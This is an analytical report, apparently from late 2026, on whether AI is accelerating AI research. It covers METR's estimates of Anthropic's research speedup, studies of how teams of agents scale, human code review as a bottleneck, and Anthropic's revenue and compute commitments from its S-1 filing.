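The estimate of 1.9 depends on where the analyst divides the old trend from the new one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two versions of this calculation that Anthropic made in April, when it released results for Claude Mythos Preview. Annual growth rose from 15.5 points to 28.8 (1.86-fold) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 points to 67.4 (4.28-fold) with the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

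The larger number came from a single jump. Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A trend line fitted to so few models depends mostly on the size of the last jump.

By November, METR had scores for three more Anthropic models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October but had not released them. Their scores rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress then returned to its old pace.

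The speedup could also be a mixture of a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The distinction matters for prediction because a jump raises capability once, for instance when a company moves to a larger kind of model, while a steeper slope adds more every month. If part of the 1.9 is a jump, Anthropic's current pace is lower than the average since October 2025 suggests.

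METR tried several such choices and got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). That range runs from almost no change to a laboratory making nearly three years of its former progress in one. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty within one method, so the wider range better shows what the index can establish.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's earlier growth had really been 21 points a year instead of 15, that alone would reduce the factor from 1.9 to 1.4.

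| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR also lists reasons its judgement could be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and further automation could speed up progress.

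### Anthropic's own lower estimates

Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious, acknowledging a substantial speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said its overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

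In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The numbers barely conflict. Both 1.5 and 1.7 fall inside METR's interval, and 1.97, though "not yet" two, is very close to it. The disagreement is mainly about what a reader of the August report would have concluded. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR said publicly that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

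The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy refers to acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the central estimate is close to a threshold, an error of a few per cent can determine whether a company reports crossing it.

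Anthropic's staff and compute grew throughout the year, so a doubling of the pace also does not show that AI could keep progress accelerating without that growth. That would require each ECI point to raise research effort by at least about 15%, according to Cunningham and colleagues' calibration.

### Slower progress on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much less dramatic picture from OpenAI and Google figures on how well AI does the work that their staff give it. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply, because real work is messier than tasks that a program can score. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

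This is a strong objection to reading benchmark time horizons as a description of what an agent can do unsupervised in a laboratory, but a weaker one to METR's findings about Anthropic. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released equally detailed figures. He also compares the horizon with very steep forecasts, and it can fall short of those and still grow.

The two bodies of evidence also cover different parts of the research process. Naam's measure covers tasks that a model finishes reliably. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly as an assistant, and an assistant can save time on a project it couldn't finish. For example, an agent might write the code for ten experiments but misread their results. It would fail the whole task, but a researcher who checks the results might still finish days earlier.

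Naam's evidence does matter for what happens next, because the research loop depends on capability gains making research faster, and METR measured the gains on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warned the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If the index keeps rising while performance on messy work rises slowly, each additional point will speed up research less than the last few did.

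A later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. As models outgrow the available tests, fewer tasks can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and estimates of the rate of improvement depend on those tasks.

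Counting discoveries would measure finished results instead of benchmark scores. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. However, such records are a poor guide to progress inside a leading laboratory, because companies keep their best training methods secret and a new method may take months to lead to a published result.

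### A steady industry and a faster laboratory

AI progress across the industry did speed up, but earlier. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

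That change came from a new training method introduced in 2024, before agents could do much research, so progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to the research loop. Since then, the best public ECI score has risen steadily by about 14 or 15 points a year, and that rate did not visibly double after October 2025.

Anthropic could still have doubled its pace without a visible change in the industry trend. The trend follows the best public model from any company, so a developer that starts behind can improve quickly without affecting the trend until it passes the leader. The trend also excludes unreleased models. As thezvi concedes, one can argue from public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The slope is steeper when unreleased models are included.

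The two trends cannot stay apart indefinitely, because growth of 29 points a year against 14 or 15 would widen the gap by about 14 points every year. If Anthropic releases models as strong as Models 2 to 4 and their successors, Epoch AI can score them on the public index, and the industry trend should steepen. If those models score no higher than the old trend predicts, Anthropic's internal benchmarks most likely measure something that the public ones do not.

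## From better models to larger systems of agents

METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by helping people with their own projects. Better models also let a laboratory run far more agents than the number of people it could hire. These models need less compute for a given piece of work, so the same chips can run more agents. They can also do longer tasks, so each agent needs less supervision. How much this speeds up research depends on how well so many agents can divide the work.

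### More agents from the same chips

A laboratory's chips limit how many agents it can run at once:

number of agents = inference compute ÷ compute per agent

Suppose a laboratory sets aside 1,000 chips and each can serve ten agents, so the laboratory can run 10,000 agents at once. If a new model does the same work with a quarter of the compute, the same chips can run 40,000. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers.

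Research speeds up by less than this because agents duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make research only ten times as fast.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce, including agents, will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In its most optimistic case, ten times as many researchers produce ten times the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The essay considers this unlikely, because people may already have found most of the practical gains, and suggests that automated researchers might only double the yearly gain or raise it by 20%. If those smaller increases also took ten times as many researchers, λ would be 0.3 or 0.08.

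Cheaper computation does not always mean more agents, because each agent may use more of it. A laboratory that uses a fourfold efficiency gain to let each agent think four times as long still has the same number of agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of code changes per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per change rose more than tenfold, partly because AI was writing a growing share of the changes.

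### Longer tasks and less supervision

A person who starts an agent every 15 minutes has four running at a time if each works for an hour before it needs attention. If each works for eight hours, 32 are running by the end of the day. With one-hour tasks, a staff of 1,000 could keep only about 4,000 agents busy, even with enough chips to run 40,000.

Time horizons overstate how long agents can work alone. They are measured in human working time and are usually set at a 50% failure rate, so someone still has to find the failures. If an agent were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, a 12-hour horizon would mean an 84% chance of finishing a three-hour task and a 25% chance of finishing a 24-hour one.

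In April 2026, Anthropic published research on what agents can do when failures are easy to find. The agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents, which designed their own experiments and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

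### Work that divides and work that does not

Adding agents helps only with the part of a job that they can do at the same time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies the speedup formula for partly automated work, 1/(1 − s + s/k), to teams. Here s is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and k is the number of agents multiplied by the fraction of their effort left after coordination. If s and that fraction are both 0.8, four agents work 2.2 times as fast as one agent working alone, 16 agents work 3.8 times as fast, and no team can work more than five times as fast. In practice, coordination tends to take a larger fraction of the effort as the team grows, so large teams do worse than this.

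*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks it. Agents in a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Every team had the same tools, prompts and total compute budget as the single agent.

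| Work | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all the teams and benchmarks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft planning, by contrast, the steps depend on each other. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which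 every agent could already see. The team also used much of its budget on messages.

Errors also pass between agents. Kim and colleagues used logs to estimate the extra work that failures between agents cause. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold. Centralised teams amplified them only 4.4-fold, because a coordinator catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, against 53% for single agents, so the 17.2-fold figure is not a ratio of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of error amplification on performance once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

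The study's budgets averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which is tiny compared with what agents use when they work for hours. A team of four has to share those tokens and also spend some on messages. Total turns grew with the number of agents raised to a power of about 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning. They tested teams of up to nine, and one older Google model performed best with seven agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose.

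### Equal compute or equal time

Many studies that favour teams of agents compare them with a single attempt by one agent, so the team uses several times as much compute. In *PACE* (2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra compute. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt and results were also available for repeated attempts by one agent. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of these when it was compared with the repeated attempts.

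In one of those studies, debate made the agents' initial answers worse, but it still appeared to help when compared with a single agent. The single agent answered 67.0% of questions correctly, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A simple majority vote over five separate answers reached 74.7%, with less compute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of why. Suppose that in each round of debate, a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to the wrong one. If 60% of agents start out right, 12% of all agents correct themselves and 6% go wrong, so accuracy rises to 66%. If 90% start out right, only 3% correct themselves while 9% go wrong, so accuracy falls to 84%. Debate lowers accuracy when more than 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of agents start out right. It can therefore hurt a group of strong models even when each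 agent is three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

Other comparisons at equal compute mostly agree. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. They argue that passing messages can only lose information that a single agent already has, so teams should catch up when one agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team given two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) argues the opposite, based mainly on general-knowledge questions and Llama 3.1, a 2024 model.

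Teams of agents can use extra compute well when the work divides into parts that a program can check. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that splits the writing of provably correct code into subgoals. Giving one team more model calls worked better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, starting again was better after about 22 calls.

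A laboratory that wants fast progress cares about time as well as compute. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch, without internet access. Their system, from Microsoft Research, has no coordinator, because a coordinator could become a bottleneck with hundreds of agents. Each agent reads what the others have done, claims a piece of work, completes and tests it, merges it into the shared code and starts again. Agents also post facts and failed approaches where all the others can find them.

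On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Some agents in the largest group became specialists in merging other agents' code, although all had started with the same instructions.

The pandoc runs also give a rough estimate of how speed depends on the number of agents. The combined time in the table is the number of agents multiplied by the time they took.

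| Agents | Time to pass 30% of pandoc's tests | Combined agent time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 minutes | 12 hours |
| 32 | 60 minutes | 32 hours |
| 128 | 30 minutes | 64 hours |

Sixteen times as many agents reached the same point three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The times come from widely spaced checkpoints on a single program, so the true λ could be quite different, and rebuilding known software is easier to divide than research. Still, the result is some evidence that the square-root rule is not too pessimistic.

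Zhan and colleagues let every group run for the same length of time, so larger groups used more compute. A single agent given the same total working time as the group of 1,024 would have run for more than eight months, and it might have rebuilt much more of pandoc. Their results support using large groups when speed matters and chips are plentiful. If chips are scarce, a laboratory may get more from a few agents that work for longer.

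*AutoSwarm* (2026) suggests that good organisation also helps on long command-line tasks. In its system, each agent is responsible for a defined part of the job with its own acceptance requirements, and agents review work before passing it on. Pass rates rose by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. Kim and colleagues had found almost no benefit from teams on shorter tasks of this kind.

### Large systems in use

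Anthropic's main internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time, which already puts the company in the tens of thousands that Hyperdimensional forecast. The count does not show how many of these agents do research or how much of their work people use.

About 50 agent workflows took 11 days to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Porting suits large groups of agents unusually well. Unlike research on training methods, it starts with a finished program that defines what the new one should do. Different agents can translate different files, and anyone can compare the behaviour of the two versions.

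Large numbers of small repairs are just as easy to divide among agents. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, though Anthropic says the work would not have been done without Claude.

### One better model or many copies

Many copies of a weak model can replace a better model when correct answers are easy to recognise. Suppose the weak model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, and a reliable test picks out the successes. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.9^n, so 22 attempts have the same chance of success as one attempt by a model that succeeds 90% of the time. If the weak model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 2,300 attempts to do as well. If it never succeeds, adding copies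 doesn't help.

Without a reliable test for correct answers, the copies of a model have to choose an answer by vote. If the model usually makes the same mistake, the wrong answer will win. More attempts then increase confidence in the answer without making it more accurate.

The older data that Cunningham and colleagues used on the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is 9 to 67 times as many researchers. This equivalence can only hold for tasks that both models can do.

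Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable units. The basic Jones equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which AI can't yet do.

In his model, the tasks that remain for people limit research output. Under his estimate of how far one task can make up for another, an unlimited number of agents that could do half of the tasks would raise output about sixfold over that of people alone. If a better AI model could do 80% of the tasks, the limit would be about 60-fold. A better model raises the limit, but many copies are needed to approach it, which is why Tadepalli's condition for an intelligence explosion has two parts.

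Better models can also make teams of agents less useful on a given task. Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to improve and coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is only a rough guide. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 later cases, but the underlying statistical effect weakened when the researchers corrected for testing many effects at once. As models improve, I expect laboratories to give existing tasks to single agents and use large groups for projects that are too big for one.

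### Human review as the limit

People still check much of what agents produce, and their capacity to check it does not grow with the number of agents. He et al. measured the consequences at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

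The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review had barely changed, and the company kept up by relying on automated reviewers and quick approvals.

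Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and fixes soon after a merge were no more common than new features. These coarse measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

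Studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code got faster approval than core members.

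AI laboratories face the same limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

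## What deployment returns to developers in money, compute and data

A laboratory that runs tens of thousands of agents needs many chips, and it pays for them with money from customers and investors. A company's accounts therefore record the economic loop, but outsiders used to know those accounts mainly from leaks. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that US companies must file before selling shares to the public. It gives the clearest view so far of how a leading developer earns money and uses its compute.

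### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Many of these customers pay for each token the model reads or writes, so an agent that works for hours brings in far more revenue than a chatbot that answers one question.

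Companies also quote a run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. These are the latest figures for the two largest independent developers:

| Developer | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Latest run rate | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | About $81 billion (end of October) | Company filings |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | About $50 billion (end of November) | Press reports |

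Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its run rate from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly figure is less certain because it comes from an unnamed person familiar with the company's results, whom Bloomberg quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had not changed for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

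Press reports in September had put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower figure partly to different accounting. The two companies also count revenue differently, so the gap between their figures is approximate.

Revenue seemed to be accelerating in the spring. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would sustain its pace once it could no longer gain by catching up with OpenAI.

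Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from more than 140% in the second, while OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50%. Their combined revenue rose about 48%, which is equivalent to 4.8-fold growth a year, about the same rate as in 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, a laboratory can improve its model and still miss its sales targets because a competitor improved more. A single developer's revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much customers will pay for better AI in general, since some of that revenue only moves between companies.

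### Chips bought with expected revenue

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it would have ordered much of the compute it used that quarter when it was earning well under $1 billion a quarter, so those orders had to rely on expectations of later revenue.

In November, Anthropic's stock market listing and a private sale of shares raised $107.3 billion, over three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. The listing succeeded even though the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, had fallen more than 11% since early October amid worry about an AI bubble, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

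Some of this money came from suppliers that will get it back as payment for chips or computing capacity. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of the shares. Such deals make it harder to tell whether an investment reflects independent confidence in AI or a supplier's interest in keeping a large customer. In this case, however, other investors put in about three times as much as the suppliers.

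Anthropic's obligations are larger still. Its November filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is 87% of a year's revenue at the October run rate. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which works out to an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year, more than its current annualized revenue.

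In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio with a compute bill of $117 billion, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a similar figure, $190 billion to $200 billion, as the company's target for 2028. The chip orders therefore make sense if Anthropic meets that target, but would look very expensive if its revenue fell far short.

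Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion, roughly 25 times as much.

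Some of the chip orders can be cancelled. Anthropic can end a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. But about 80% of the company's spending in an earlier $518 billion estimate either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

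Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Institutional investors lend the money to build the systems, and Anthropic's long-term payments are meant to repay them. Because Anthropic is a young company, Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk, which makes repayment more dependable. A developer can therefore use much larger companies' credit to buy chips before it has earned the money, but those companies share the losses if the revenue never arrives.

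The cloud companies are making the same bet on a larger scale. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates total about $131 billion, 18% of that $725 billion. The comparison is rough because the four companies also use data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, which already make money.

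OpenAI depends on investors more than Anthropic does. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, and its revenue covered about 97% of its costs. (Its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months comes mainly from a non-cash accounting charge that rises with the company's valuation.) If investors lost confidence, OpenAI would have to cut spending much sooner than Anthropic, which could pay for most of its present operations but not for the expansion it has ordered.

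### Customers and research compete for chips

A chip that serves customers earns money now, but it could instead run experiments that improve the next model. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between these uses, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out much of the split from the company's S-1.

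| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Research and internal use took about half of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2025 and at least two thirds a year later. Epoch AI estimated that for 2025 as a whole, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so research made up about 60% of the total. So as sales grew, Anthropic put most of its additional compute into building better models.

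Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so using compute for research meant giving up a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving $1 billion of compute from research to serving customers might have earned it up to $7 billion more. The actual gain would have been lower, since Anthropic would presumably have served its most valuable customers first, and partners who resell Claude take a cut.

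Anthropic would spend this way if it expected research to bring in more money later, or feared losing its customers otherwise. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving both reasons. He describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A prospectus is meant to persuade investors, so its account of the strategy is not neutral evidence, but the spending is consistent with that account.

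When sales rise faster than the supply of chips, the two uses compete more sharply. Anthropic responded in the third quarter by renting short-term capacity, which costs more per unit. Its compute bill reached $9.86 billion, more than in the first half of the year, according to the research firm Sacra. The bill was about 77% higher than in the second quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because Anthropic spent $5 billion on these rentals.

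Money and compute have to be counted separately because a developer with twice the revenue may get much less than twice the chips if everyone else is also trying to buy them. Todd notes that the cost of renting compute historically fell by about 30% a year as chips improved, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

The leading developers have so far obtained chips faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company can keep this up only by taking a growing share of the total. If it started with 10% and both rates continued, it would hold 32% after four years and 100% after eight. Well before then, its growth would have to slow to that of the world's chip supply, which is limited by manufacturing, electricity and construction.

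### How lower prices affect the loop

Developers keep making the same capability cheaper. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because the newer model has a lower price and is more efficient, and that the change did not reduce margins. OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below two of its other models and aimed it at high-volume work such as processing invoices.

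After a 40% price cut, customers have to buy 67% more for revenue to stay the same. They might give a model more of the work they already use it for, or use it on tasks that were not worth the old price. To show how much usage could grow, Todd gives the example of a coding task that would take a person an hour and cost $30, but that Claude Code could do for about $0.30. At one hundredth of the human cost, customers can accept many failed attempts as long as they can recognise a good result.

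For every $100 that existing customers spent on Claude a year earlier, they were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Falling prices can't be the only cause, because the models also improved over the same year.

The effect of a price cut on the money available for research depends on whether it comes from efficiency or competition. If a new model needs 40% less compute per task and its price falls by 40%, each chip brings in as much revenue as before. If competition forces the same price cut but the compute per task doesn't change, each chip brings in 40% less, and the developer has less to spend on the next model. Customers may not notice which of the two caused a price cut. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it may have to lower its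 prices, and OpenAI's recent growth came partly from aggressive price cuts.

Better hardware and software help to ease the competition for chips between customers and research. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* item that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Developers can use this extra capacity to serve more customers without taking chips from research, or to run more research agents without turning customers away.

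### Released and unreleased models

A laboratory's staff can use a model before anyone outside has access to it, so the research loop can run without customers. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic could already have been speeding up research without bringing in revenue.

The economic loop depends on money from outside the company. This usually comes from customers after a release, but investors can provide it earlier if they expect a good product and believe what they hear about the unreleased model. Until its release, the model uses chips and brings in no sales, so a long delay makes the developer more dependent on investors' patience.

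Developers often limit who can use a new model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, variants of the same underlying model. It restricts Mythos to organisations that it has vetted for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. This reduces both misuse and the number of customers who can pay for the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's own researchers can still use the model, so restrictions on release weaken the economic loop more than the research loop.

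Public figures on capability and revenue can therefore lag behind progress inside a laboratory. If developers kept their best models private for longer, research could speed up for months before sales or public benchmarks showed it. Conversely, a developer could earn record revenue by selling an older model to many more customers while its research made little progress.

### Data from users

Developers also learn from deployment what people want from a model and where it fails. When a user accepts a suggestion, rewrites an answer or gives up on a task, the developer can use that behaviour in training. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest use compute without paying for a subscription, but OpenAI can now earn money from advertisements, and free users' behaviour can still help improve the product.

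The code editor Cursor gives an unusually direct example. Its Tab model watches a programmer work and suggests the next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company described how it trains this model by reinforcement learning on live use. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

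0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

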